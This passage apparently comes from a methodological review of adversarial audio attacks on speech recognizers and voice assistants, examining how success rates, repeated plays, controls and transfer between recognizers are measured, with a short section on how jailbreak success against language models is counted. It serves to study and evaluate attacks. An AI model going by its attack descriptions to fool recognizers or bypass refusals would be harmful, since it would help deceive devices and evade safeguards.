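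Results for single test conditions vary too much to support such claims. With a JBL loudspeaker in the bedroom, the Echo accepted 6 of 7 examples at 15 centimetres, 2 at 30, 2 at 50, 3 at 1 metre and 4 at 2 metres. The rise beyond 50 centimetres seems unlikely to have an acoustic cause.

The combined results are more reliable, though the 42 results in each cell come from only 14 files. At 1 and 2 metres, the two rooms can be compared twelve times with the same loudspeaker, assistant and distance. The bedroom had the higher success rate in ten of these comparisons and tied in two, so the difference between these rooms is probably real. Over all distances, the loudspeaker mattered in the meeting room, where the JBL reached 26% and the other two 51% and 59%, but not in the bedroom, where all three were between 57% and 63%.

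### What repeated attempts do to the number

If each play succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ plays is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

| Chance per play | Within 3 plays | Within 10 plays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 15% | 39% | 80% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 43% | 81% | 99.6% |

ALIF's best success rates were 81% on the cloud services, with three recordings allowed, and 80% on the Echo, with ten plays allowed. If all examples were equally good, the chance of success per play would be about 43% for the services and only 15% for the Echo.

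Examples usually aren't equally good, and this changes the calculation. Suppose that the average chance per play is 20% in each of these cases:

| How the 20% average arises | Share of examples that succeed within 10 plays |
|---|---|
| Every example works 20% of the time | 89% |
| Half work 40% of the time, half never | 50% |
| One in five always works, the rest never | 20% |

For a given average success rate per play, differences between examples always lower the share that succeed within ten plays, because extra plays don't help files that always work or never do. An 80% success rate within ten plays therefore implies an average of at least 15% per play. The average could be as high as 80%, if eight of the ten commands worked every time and two never did. Distinguishing these cases requires the results of individual plays, which Cheng and colleagues don't give.

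The same problem occurs in research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, drew 49 answers to each request under many settings for how randomly the model chose its words. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They conclude that the two rates measure different things, and that comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

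Unequal numbers of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on the same model. One led by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 after the team limited both to five answers per request. The change also reduced how many separate searches one attack ran, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The team also warns that the simple formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty.

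Controls need as many attempts as the attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a model without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 answers at a very random setting, whereas an earlier study had reported 31% from one answer each. Audio researchers should play the unaltered recording as often as the altered one, especially when testing untargeted attacks. If a recognizer has a 10% chance of making a mistake each time it hears a clean sentence, it has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten plays.

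### Why ten plays are not ten examples

When one file is played ten times, the perturbation and the command stay the same, and the equipment and its position usually do too. Little changes except the background noise and the moment the recording starts. A file that comfortably fools the recognizer once will probably fool it again, and more plays may not help a file that misses by a wide margin.

In the best-matched office test by Ettenhofer and colleagues, 42 of 500 plays succeeded, and 20 of those successes came from two recordings that worked all ten times. If every play had had the same independent 8.4% chance of success, the probability of a given recording working all ten times would have been about 2 in 100 billion.

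Statisticians correct for such repetition with an effective sample size. For $n$ files played $m$ times each,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely plays of the same file agree. If they are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and every play counts in full. If they always agree, $\rho$ is 1 and ten plays count as one. For the office test, $\rho$ comes to at least 0.43 even if the other 22 successes were spread over 22 different recordings. The 500 plays are therefore worth at most about 100 independent ones for estimating how often the attack works in general.

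Repeated plays measure how reliable each file is, but they can't replace testing more files. Protopopov's 40% comes from ten plays of a single adversarial example, so it doesn't show how often another would succeed.

### How wide the intervals are

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, its limits are

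$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

Zero successes in ten trials is consistent with any true success rate from 0% to 28%, so an attack that works a quarter of the time could fail all ten. Two successes in 20 are consistent with true rates from 3% to 30%, and six in seven with 49% to 97%. Szurley and Kolter report three perfect transcripts in four trials for their two-loudspeaker test, which fits 30% to 95%. ALIF's success rate of "more than 40%" on the Echo in loud noise is 3 of 7, which fits 16% to 75%.

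The next table applies the same method to differences that papers report or imply. The last column uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to give the probability of a difference at least this large if the two true rates were equal.

| Comparison | Counts | 95% intervals | Probability if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettenhofer and colleagues: "Please open the door", simulated rooms and office | at least 43 of 49; 0 of 49 | 76–94%; 0–7% | almost zero |
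| Cheng and colleagues: 20 additional commands, Echo and Cortana | 19 of 20; 10 of 20 | 76–99%; 30–70% | 0.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues: Echo in the bedroom, 15 cm and 2 m | 6 of 7; 1 of 7 | 49–97%; 3–51% | 3% |
| Schönherr and colleagues: short response, least and most reverberation | 5 of 20; 0 of 20 | 11–47%; 0–16% | 5% |
| Cheng and colleagues: Echo in the bedroom, 15 cm and 50 cm | 6 of 7; 3 of 7 | 49–97%; 16–75% | 27% |
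| Schönherr and colleagues: lecture room and office, clear path | 2 of 20; 1 of 20 | 3–30%; 1–24% | 100% |

The first row counts examples that worked at least once, so repeated plays can't inflate it. Since 86% of all simulated tests succeeded, at least 43 of the 49 examples must have worked in at least one simulated test, while none worked in the office. Reasonable confidence intervals for these two results would not overlap. The large drop that AdvSV 2.0 found for the speaker recognizer RawNet is also reliable, because it is based on thousands of recordings.

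The two middle rows are borderline. The Echo's drop from 6 to 1 is one of the largest in a table of 60 cells, and a table that size will contain some large gaps by chance. The result from Schönherr and colleagues has more support than its counts alone provide, because the word error rate also rose from 42% to 92%. That rate reflects how many words were wrong in each failed transcript, which a count of exact matches leaves out.

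Estimating a success rate of 50% with an interval of about 10 percentage points on either side requires around 92 independent examples. Peer reviewers asked Cheng and colleagues to test more than 12 targets, though they acknowledged that 12 was in line with earlier work. The team added 20 commands and replied that a further increase "would not yield additional technical challenges". More commands would have made the estimated success rates more precise, even if making the extra examples posed no new technical challenges.

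At the same distortion setting, the attack's success rate on the Echo rose from 6 of 10 with the original commands to 19 of 20 with the additional ones, while on Cortana it fell from 7 of 12 to 10 of 20. The two assistants had looked about equally easy to attack with the original commands, but the Echo looked much easier with the additional ones.

### What researchers remove before the physical test

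The new commands include "play music", "good morning" and "tell me a story", while the original set included "transfer the payment" and "navigate to my office". This may be why the Echo did better, although the paper doesn't test this. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), which introduced NI-Occam, describes its ten commands for cloud services as ones the target systems were expected to recognize. Choosing such commands makes sense, because a failed attack is hard to interpret if the recognizer can't understand the plain command either. But the resulting success rate applies to easily recognized commands and may be too high for others.

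Some files also drop out before anyone plays them. Schönherr and colleagues kept the stricter denominator of 20 after removing clipped examples, but they don't say how many they removed. If they removed eight, 2 of 20 (10%) would become 2 of 12 (17%) among the playable files. Ettenhofer and colleagues' 86%, by contrast, excludes recordings for which the search found no example. Either denominator can be right, depending on its use. Someone choosing a defence may want to know how often an available file works, while someone estimating an attacker's total effort has to include the failed searches.

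A success rate can also leave out whole recognizers. Cheng and colleagues could not make high-quality examples for Google's service, and Google doesn't appear in their success tables. They disclose this, but only in the discussion near the end. Counting Google as 12 failures would have lowered the average success rate from 81% to 65%.

A failed first round can also lead researchers to change the attack. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, the physical tests reused the audio from the file tests, and one recognizer, Kaldi-DNN, transcribed none of it successfully. The team then altered the audio further for that recognizer. This is reasonable because attackers would adapt in the same way, but researchers should report the number of rounds with the result.

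Selection is most misleading when it uses the playback results. Suppose a team has ten examples, each of which works exactly half the time, and plays each one ten times. The best of them will succeed in about 7.4 plays on average, by luck. If the team reports that example's score, readers will see 74%, but the example would succeed only about 50% of the time in a fresh set of plays. ALIF's team avoided this problem when choosing among candidate files, because it chose each file before playing it, but it chose the best setting after playback.

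### When one success is enough

Many authors defend generous rules for counting success by pointing out that an attacker may need only one success. Schönherr and colleagues use this argument for their low success rates. Yakura and Sakuma found that accepting a 50% success rate instead of 100% allowed a much quieter disturbance, and they similarly argue that an attack that works in half of its plays can still be a major threat.

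For some attacks, it is reasonable to count one success in several tries, or to report only the best file. An attacker can play the same file ten times to a smart speaker in an empty house, and only one play has to unlock the door. An attacker can also buy the same model of speaker, test a hundred files at home and bring the best one. An average over all 100 files would understate what that attacker can do.

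The case for counting an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works is weaker when each play takes a long time or may alert someone, or when a voice login may lock the account after a few failures. An attacker who chooses the best file in advance also needs it to work as well in the victim's room as in their own. Replaying one file avoids this problem, but doesn't help if the file never works in the victim's room.

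Counting an attack as successful if any of several plays works shows whether the attack is possible, while the success rate per play shows how reliable it is. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) that aims to show an attack can succeed from red teaming that aims to produce comparable measurements. One success in a hundred plays proves that a device is vulnerable, but it can't show that one attack is better than another or that a defence has helped.

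Nguyen and colleagues recommend explicit definitions of success, equal numbers of attempts, and results that show how failures of the safeguards accumulate over repeated attempts. For audio, it would be enough to play every example the same number of times, including those that failed as files, and list how often each one succeeded. Readers could then calculate the chance of success within ten plays for an unattended speaker, or within three for a bank that allows three login attempts.

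## Do attacks that work on a cloud speech service also work on commercial voice assistants?

Success on a cloud speech service is a poor guide to success on the same company's voice assistant. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid spoken commands in songs and got 39 of 40 commands to work on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and the Amazon Echo. Three years later, Wang and colleagues recreated the attack for a survey of voice attacks. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services each recognized the hidden command in ten out of ten files, but no assistant carried out any command when the team played such files aloud.

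The contradiction matters beyond this one attack because attackers often develop their audio against the cloud service, which accepts files and returns transcripts. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume in *SMACK*, as Chen and colleagues did, that a company's cloud service and its assistant are similar. But an assistant also has to detect its wake word, clean up the sound from its own microphones, sometimes check who is speaking, and turn the transcript into an action, and an attack can fail at any of these stages.

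### What the original papers tested

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate each company's cloud service and used it with the open-source recognizer Kaldi to make their attack files. They kept every file that the service transcribed as the hidden command, because a file that worked on the service would not necessarily work on the device. They then tested the files with high confidence scores on the assistants. They counted a command as successful if the assistant carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays.

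A file that works in only one play out of ten would pass this rule 82% of the time. However, the paper's appendix lists the successful plays for each command, and most files did much better than that:

| Target | Commands that passed | Successful plays |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant on a phone | 10 of 10 | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Google Home Mini | 9 of 10 | 185 of 270 (69%) |
| Cortana on a phone | 10 of 10 | 147 of 300 (49%) |
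| Amazon Echo | 10 of 10 | 177 of 300 (59%) |
| IBM's cloud service, given a recording of the playback | 10 of 10 | 158 of 300 (53%) |

The four assistants responded in 629 of 1,170 plays, or 54%. The total excludes the one command that failed on Google Home, for which the paper gives no count. The loudspeaker stood 5 to 50 centimetres from most devices and up to 2 metres from the Echo.

Amazon's results went against the usual pattern. The attack worked for only 4 of 10 commands on the company's transcription service but for all 10 on the Echo. The service also failed to recognize some plain synthetic recordings of the commands, while the Echo always recognized them. The team suggested that Amazon used different models for the two, or set a lower threshold for commands on the Echo. Testing only the service would have underestimated the risk to the Echo.

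*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* reports success rates of 100% on cloud services and 52% on assistants, but these figures come from different attacks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much success is lost through playback. The cloud attack, Occam, works only on audio files and queries the service up to 30,000 times. It starts from audio that the service already recognizes as the command and gradually makes it sound more like something harmless, so the 100% success rate follows from the method. The meaningful result is how faint the disturbance becomes.

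The second attack, NI-Occam, never queries its target. The researchers played its files 15 centimetres from five assistants in a quiet laboratory, with three tries per file, and 26 of 50 worked. These two numbers are not enough to calculate a playback loss. When they allowed more tries, the success rate levelled off at 70% after 17 plays, so the remaining files probably had little or no chance of working.

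*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* describes attacks on assistants such as Alexa in its threat model but does not test any assistant. The researchers put a microphone about 30 centimetres from a loudspeaker "to simulate an ASR device" and sent the recordings to the recognizers as files. Across five commercial services, 16 of 20 recordings produced the full command. The researchers left out wake phrases because companies tune their products to detect them, which would have biased the results. The experiment shows that the distorted commands can still be recognized after playback over a loudspeaker at short range, but it doesn't include anything an assistant does before recognition.

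### The 2023 re-test

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for several kinds of attack. They uploaded files to three cloud services and played sounds to five assistants through one loudspeaker, a JBL Charge 4. Each cell below gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Attack | Google service | Amazon service | Microsoft service | Google Home | Echo | Cortana | Siri | Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
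| Commands rebuilt from a few sound features | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered phases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short slices reversed | 9 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeded up | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed and speeded up | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Robust" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpecPatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
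| SMACK | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first five rows cover obfuscated commands, which are speech distorted until people struggle to understand it. The attacks in the next three rows add a disturbance to other audio, and SMACK changes how a sentence is spoken.

The closest comparison is between the three cloud services the team tested and the assistants from the same companies, Google Home, the Echo and Cortana. The obfuscated commands worked in 78 of 150 tests on the services and in 15 of 150 on the assistants. Successes for Devil's Whisper fell from 22 of 30 to none, while those for SMACK fell much less, from 9 of 30 to 5.

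Three rows are zero throughout, including for the cloud services. Those attacks, as Wang and colleagues made them, didn't fool the commercial recognizers even without playback. These rows aren't evidence that an assistant is harder to fool than a cloud service, and averaging them in would obscure the results for attacks where the comparison is informative.

SMACK changes the rhythm, pitch and speed of a spoken sentence, without adding noise, until the recognizer returns a different sentence. Yu and colleagues report an average success rate of 84.9% across five speech recognizers. The altered audio is still clear speech, so loudspeaker playback and noise removal should weaken the attack less than they weaken one that relies on faint added noise. However, Wang and colleagues note that the method can only produce a transcript that resembles what the speaker says, and that anyone nearby can hear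 the sentence.

Of the 10 SMACK files made to attack Google's cloud speech service, 8 worked there and 4 worked on Google Home. With so few files, a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time even if the two targets were equally vulnerable. The corresponding gap for Devil's Whisper, 10 to 0, is far too large to be due to chance.

### What the control rules out

As a control for Devil's Whisper, Wang and colleagues played the plain command inside the same music, "maintaining the same signal power". The recognizers understood every sample, so the music alone didn't cause the failure.

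The paper says that "ASR models" recognized the samples, which could mean the assistants themselves or the cloud services transcribing a recording. It is also unclear whether the spoken command had the same power as the hidden disturbance it replaced or the same power as the music.

The second reading would make the control much easier to pass, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. They mixed plain synthetic commands into songs and played them to the assistants. When the commands were about as strong as the disturbance in the team's own attack, seven of the eight failed in all ten plays. Those seven were 9 to 14 decibels weaker than the song. To roughly match the attack's success rates, the team generally had to make the commands much louder relative to the music. The commands were then at most about 7 decibels weaker than the song, and one was slightly stronger.

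NI-Occam ran a similar control. Plain commands that were 7 decibels weaker than the other audio worked for 10 of 50 combinations of command and assistant. If Wang and colleagues made their commands only as loud as a faint disturbance, their perfect result conflicts with both earlier experiments. If they made the commands as loud as the music, all three results agree, but their control used a stronger signal than the attack.

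Even on the stricter reading, the control rules out only masking. Ordinary speech survives many changes that would destroy a finely tuned disturbance, including a loudspeaker's uneven response, echoes, noise removal and a change of recognizer. Any of these would let the plain command work and make the hidden one fail, so the control can't show which was responsible.

When an attack fails on a commercial assistant, a recording made beside the device could help show why. The researcher would upload it to the same company's cloud service. If the service transcribed the hidden command, the cause of the failure would lie inside the assistant. If it did not, the loudspeaker or the room had probably damaged the attack before it reached the assistant. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

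### Did the assistants filter out the attack?

Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-processing in commercial devices removed the hidden disturbance, though they did not test this. The explanation is plausible, since a product that cleans up speech isn't designed to preserve sounds that don't resemble speech.

Several software experiments show that processing audio can stop attacks from working. Chen and colleagues took recordings that had fooled IBM's service and reduced their sampling rate, which discards the higher frequencies. At 5,600 samples per second, 20% of the attacks still worked, and at 5,200 none did. The service still recognized ordinary speech treated the same way. This reduction is probably harsher than anything a voice assistant does, because it removes everything above 2,800 hertz and leaves a narrower band than an old telephone line.

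Milder processing can also stop most attack files from working. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, 2 of 10 Occam files still worked after the lighter of two smoothing filters was applied. For NI-Occam, the version designed for playback, 4 of 10 files still worked under both filters.

Wang and colleagues tested possible defences by running the attacks through WaveGuard, a set of software transformations meant to disrupt adversarial audio, and counting how often the transcript changed. Lowering and restoring the sampling rate disrupted 8 of 10 Devil's Whisper files but only 3 of 10 from SMACK. Rebuilding the sound from a coarse description of its spectrum disrupted 9 Devil's Whisper files and 1 SMACK file. SMACK, which survived processing better, was also the attack that worked on some assistants. This fits the pre-processing explanation,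 but it would also fit damage done by the loudspeaker or the room.

The original Devil's Whisper results count against the explanation that assistants' audio processing removes most hidden disturbances, at least for devices in 2019. The team's files worked in 54% of plays on assistants and in 53% when a phone recorded the playback and IBM's service transcribed it, which bypasses the assistants' processing. If that processing removed most of the disturbances, the files should have worked noticeably less often on the assistants. The comparison is rough because the IBM tests used different sentences and a different recognizer, but a nearly total loss would still be obvious.

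For obfuscated commands, the evidence points more towards the assistant as the cause of failure. In 2019, 16 of 20 reversed-slice recordings worked on commercial services after travelling through the air. In the re-test, files of the same type worked in only 7 of 30 tests on the Google, Amazon and Microsoft assistants. The re-test used longer reversed slices than the 2019 team had, which should have made the speech easier to recognize. The two teams worked four years apart, with different equipment and distances, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

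#### Rejection of noisy input

The second suggested cause is that assistants ignore noisy commands to avoid waking up by accident. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea while studying FakeBob, an attack on speaker recognition. They replayed the wake phrases of registered users and added white noise at different levels. Google Home, Siri and Bixby all responded reliably when the speech was at least 15 decibels stronger than the noise. When it was only 5 decibels stronger, Google Home still woke up 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never.

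FakeBob's playback examples had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0 decibels, so Siri and Bixby would probably have rejected them even if the voice had matched. Sensitivity to noise may also explain why neither assistant responded to any obfuscated command. It explains Google Home's failure to respond to Devil's Whisper less well, because Google Home tolerated noise fairly well. The test also used wake phrases in steady noise, and an assistant may treat a command mixed with music quite differently.

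Chen and colleagues had suspected something similar in Siri. After their files stopped working on it in 2019, they tried eight plain commands mixed with songs, and only one worked. They concluded that Apple might have updated Siri to ignore speech over music. But in NI-Occam's 2021 control tests, 5 of 10 plain commands mixed with other audio worked on Siri, more than on any other assistant. So by then Siri either had no general rule against mixed audio or had one that didn't work consistently.

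#### Wake words, different recognizers and corrected transcripts

Some attacks may fail because the phrase is too short to provide context, rather than because the assistant cleans up the sound. Wang and colleagues found that the recognizers missed every obfuscated wake phrase tested, including "Alexa" and "Ok Google", but often recognized longer commands such as "turn on airplane mode". They attribute this to context, since a recognizer can infer a missing word from the words around it but has little context for a single name. An assistant in standby doesn't process a command if it misses the wake phrase before it.

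The paper doesn't say whether someone woke the assistants before playing the obfuscated commands. If nobody did, the low scores mainly measure wake-word detection, which a cloud service doesn't perform. In Devil's Whisper, Chen and colleagues included the wake phrase in the hidden command for most devices but woke Siri beforehand. NI-Occam's ten commands contain no wake phrase, so the researchers presumably woke the assistants first. NI-Occam therefore didn't have to get a disguised wake phrase recognized, as Devil's Whisper had to on the Echo.

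The voice assistant may also use a different recognizer from the company's public speech service. Amazon's 2019 results are the clearest sign of this. An audio file tuned to the public service could then fail on the device even without any filtering, because it was made for a different model.

An attack on a voice assistant can fail even after the recognizer makes a mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, Bixby misheard one SMACK example, "typhoon is coming", as "an iPhone is coming", but then corrected the transcript to something more sensible. The attack would have counted as a success against a transcription service that stopped at the first version.

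### How well did the re-test reproduce the attacks?

Zero successes in ten tests is consistent with a true success rate of up to 28%, so the table can't show that any one assistant is safe from an attack. But Devil's Whisper failed all 50 tests on five assistants and succeeded in every test on two services, so the small number of tests isn't the main weakness of this evidence.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many times they played each file. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 30 plays and NI-Occam's researchers allowed three, so a single play per file would be a stricter test. But that alone couldn't explain the result. If each file had a 54% chance of working, as in the original plays, ten different files would all fail on a given assistant in about one of every 2,400 such tests.

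The choice of files could explain more of the difference. Chen and colleagues collected many files that fooled the service, then looked for ones that also worked on the assistant, and their 54% applies to the files left after that search. Wang and colleagues report that their files worked on the services, but they don't describe testing a larger set on each assistant and keeping the best. An ordinary file that fools the service may be much less likely to work on the device than the files in the original paper's appendix. Both teams' results could then be correct, because Chen and colleagues' result would apply to files a patient attacker can find, and Wang and colleagues' to typical files.

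Wang and colleagues may also have changed the method in their re-test. They write that they made the Devil's Whisper files using "gradient estimation", which in their paper means querying the target repeatedly to find small changes that bring its output closer to the command. The original attack calculated those changes on the substitute model and on Kaldi, and used the cloud service to label training audio and check the results. "Gradient estimation" may be loose wording, but if it is accurate, the team tested a different attack under the same name.

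Attempts to reproduce this attack have given uneven results, even when the audio was sent as files. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* reports that the original procedure succeeded with 5 of 10 commands on Google's service and 8 of 10 on Microsoft's. Chen and colleagues had succeeded with all 10 on both services, and Wang and colleagues later did the same. The commands and the versions of the services differed between studies, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

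It is also unclear why the altered-phase attack failed on every cloud service in the re-test. The 2019 researchers reported that it had often worked, though less well than reversing slices. Either the services had changed or the new version distorted the speech more than the original did. Wang and colleagues measured the new version's intelligibility at 0.06, compared with 0.42 for the reversed speech, so there may have been little left for any recognizer to detect.

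The tests also differed in distance. Wang and colleagues put the microphone 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker for the obfuscated commands, compared with about 30 centimetres in the 2019 experiment. They give no distance for Devil's Whisper or SMACK. If they also used 50 centimetres for those, that was at the far end of the range for most devices in the original Devil's Whisper tests. At the same volume, moving a device from 15 to 50 centimetres away weakens the direct sound by about 10 decibels, so echoes and background noise become relatively stronger.

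#### Which attack was "Robust"?

The table's "Robust" row probably has the wrong reference. It cites Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, which they designed for audio files. But Wang and colleagues say they chose attacks "that allow airborne transmission", and their own overview lists Carlini and Wagner's attack as digital only. Yakura and Sakuma's attack fits the row much better, because it also targeted DeepSpeech, the overview lists it as airborne, and their paper's title begins with "Robust".

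Which attack the team used matters for interpreting earlier research, but doesn't change what readers can conclude about assistants. Neither attack was designed to transfer from DeepSpeech to a commercial recognizer, and the files failed on all three services before any playback. If the team did use Carlini and Wagner's method, failure through the air was also to be expected. If they used Yakura and Sakuma's, the result doesn't contradict the original experiment, which played the sounds to the recognizer they were made for.

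### Other attacks and newer assistants

Other papers report successes on devices that the re-test did not cover. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes an over-the-air attack that works on five commercial voice-controlled devices. The rate of more than 95% in its abstract is for getting past three systems designed to detect speech from a loudspeaker, not for attacking the devices. Cheng and colleagues' ALIF attack (2024) also worked on an Echo and on Cortana.

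For speaker recognition, *Pushing the Practicality of Black-Box Audio Attacks against Speaker Recognition Models* reports success rates of 47.9% to 58.3% on smart devices including Apple's HomePod, the Echo and Google Home. The attack files succeeded 45.8% to 80.8% of the time on open-source models without playback. In the re-test, two sets of ten FakeBob files had each failed completely on Google, Siri and Bixby. The FakeBob files were made on older types of recognizer and also failed on a newer open-source one, so their failure on assistants was weak evidence about attacks designed to transfer better.

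These results suggest that an attack can score highly on a cloud service and still fail on a commercial assistant. They also suggest that when one set of files fails on an assistant, other files may still work, so it is hard to conclude from the re-test that commercial assistants had become resistant to adversarial audio in general.

All of these device results predate the move to assistants built on large language models. More recent playback tests often use other equipment. Liao and colleagues recorded their attacks on smartphones in 2026, and *AudioJailbreak* used an iPhone for its main playback test on language models in 2025. These tests play sound in a real room, but they don't measure how a smart speaker's microphone array, wake-word detector and noise removal would affect an attack.

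A language model could make an assistant either easier or harder to attack. The cloud services in the re-test used context to recover long obfuscated commands, and a better language model might recover more of them. But Bixby used context to discard an implausible transcript, which worked against the attacker. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to play the same files to the finished assistant and record both its transcript and its action.

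## Do results survive a different recognizer or a later version of the same one?

An audio attack can fail on a new recognizer even when researchers send it the file directly instead of playing it aloud. A file made to produce one exact sentence usually fails on a separately trained recognizer, but a file that only has to cause errors often works on recognizers it wasn't made for.

The new recognizer may have a different architecture (network design), or the same architecture but come from a new training run. It may also be a commercial service that the company has updated since the researchers made the attack file, and outsiders rarely know how much changed.

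### Why a working file can fail elsewhere

A recognizer in effect divides all possible recordings into regions, one for each transcript, separated by decision boundaries. A targeted attack alters a recording until it crosses into the region for the attacker's sentence, and many attacks stop soon after, leaving the recording close to a boundary. A second recognizer has slightly different boundaries, so it may not transcribe the same recording as the attacker's sentence.

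Let $g_A(x')$ be the target sentence's lead over its closest rival when recognizer $A$ scores the example $x'$. The example works on $A$ if this lead is above zero. For recognizer $B$,

$$g_B(x') = g_A(x') + e(x'),$$

where $e(x')$ is the disagreement between the two recognizers about this recording. Two good recognizers mostly agree about ordinary speech, because both learned from it. Nothing in their training made them agree about adversarial audio, so $e(x')$ can easily outweigh a small lead.

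Many playback tests change the recognizer and the acoustics at once. Leaving aside the odd file that starts working only when played, the chance of success on $B$ through a loudspeaker is

$$P(\text{works on } B \text{ as a file}) \times P(\text{survives playback} \mid \text{works on } B \text{ as a file}).$$

If the first factor is zero, a failed playback test reveals nothing about the room. For example, three attacks in the 2023 re-test by Wang and colleagues failed on every cloud service even before they were played aloud. A tester can separate the two causes by recording the playback once and giving the recording to both recognizers. If $A$ returns the target and $B$ does not, the loudspeaker and the room did not cause $B$'s failure.

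### The same design, trained again

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to hide eleven sentences, such as "open the door" and "text mom i need money", in 98 recordings that all nine copies transcribed correctly.

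None of the resulting 17,243 examples produced its target sentence on another copy, even among that copy's ten most likely transcripts. The team then trained more copies with identical seeds, but still no examples transferred. The team attributes the failure to the graphics processors used for training, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run.

A second attack, designed to make the recognizer more confident in the target, also never transferred. The published total for this attack, 239,968 examples, omits the row for "open the door". All nine rows add up to 304,261.

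These counts overstate the number of separate trials because the team saved several versions from a single search. The 17,243 examples come from at most 1,078 combinations of recording and sentence. Even so, zero successes in 1,078 independent trials would put the true rate below about 0.4%.

The team also tried a much easier target than a command, the transcript that the recognizer already ranked second or third for the recording. For example, the goal might be to turn "Mary had a little lamb" into "Mary belittled a lamb".

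| Target | Transfer, fainter disturbance | Transfer, louder disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |
| A chosen sentence | 0% | 0% |

The louder examples also had higher confidence, so they were farther from the decision boundary, and a shift in that boundary was less likely to make them fail.

The survey's abstract states that attacks "almost universally fail to transfer", which is a broader claim than these experiments support, because they covered one architecture and counted only exact sentence matches. Abdullah and colleagues themselves note that signal-processing attacks, which exploit how a recognizer extracts features from sound, do transfer.

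### What makes an exact sentence hard to transfer

Two years later, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, examined why attacks rarely transfer between recognizers. On DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they removed or changed. So they built a tiny recognizer for the spoken numbers one to nine, trained five copies with the same settings and seed, and changed one component at a time.

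| Change to the number recognizer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the fixed summary of frequencies | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame | 88% |
| One answer for the whole clip replaces a string of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four spoken numbers instead of one | 4% |

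The 99% transfer rate counts against the earlier explanation. All five copies had gone through the same kind of slightly variable training, yet nearly every example transferred when the recognizer gave a single answer. Small differences between training runs therefore can't prevent transfer by themselves, but they matter when the attacker needs a whole series of outputs to be right.

The 4% transfer rate in the last row is close to what we would expect from the length of the sequence alone. If each number transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four transfer with probability $0.42^4$, or about 3%. Length explains only part of DeepSpeech's result. At the 19% rate for the larger vocabulary, a three-word command would transfer about 0.7% of the time, so the 2,253 examples for "open the door" should have produced about 15 successes. The study suggests that DeepSpeech's far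 larger network and vocabulary reduce transfer further.

Speaker recognizers give one answer per recording, which may be why attacks on them transfer much better. In the AdvSV 2.0 tests, most examples made on three other recognizers also fooled RawNet, even after playback.

In their 2021 survey, Chen and colleagues dispute the emphasis on differences between models. They suspect that the 2020 examples were too closely fitted to DeepSpeech and that sturdier examples would have transferred. The effect of confidence on the easier targets partly supports them, but the high-confidence attack on DeepSpeech failed too. Their better evidence is CommanderSong, whose makers added random noise during the search so that the songs would survive playback.

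### From Kaldi to other recognizers

CommanderSong made its songs to attack Kaldi and then tried them on two products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. It uploaded the songs to iFLYREC, a transcription service, and played them through a loudspeaker to phones running iFLYTEK Input, a dictation app.

| Hidden command | iFLYREC, file | iFLYTEK Input, played |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane mode on | 66% | 0% |
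| Open the door | 100% | 100% |
| Good night | 100% | 100% |

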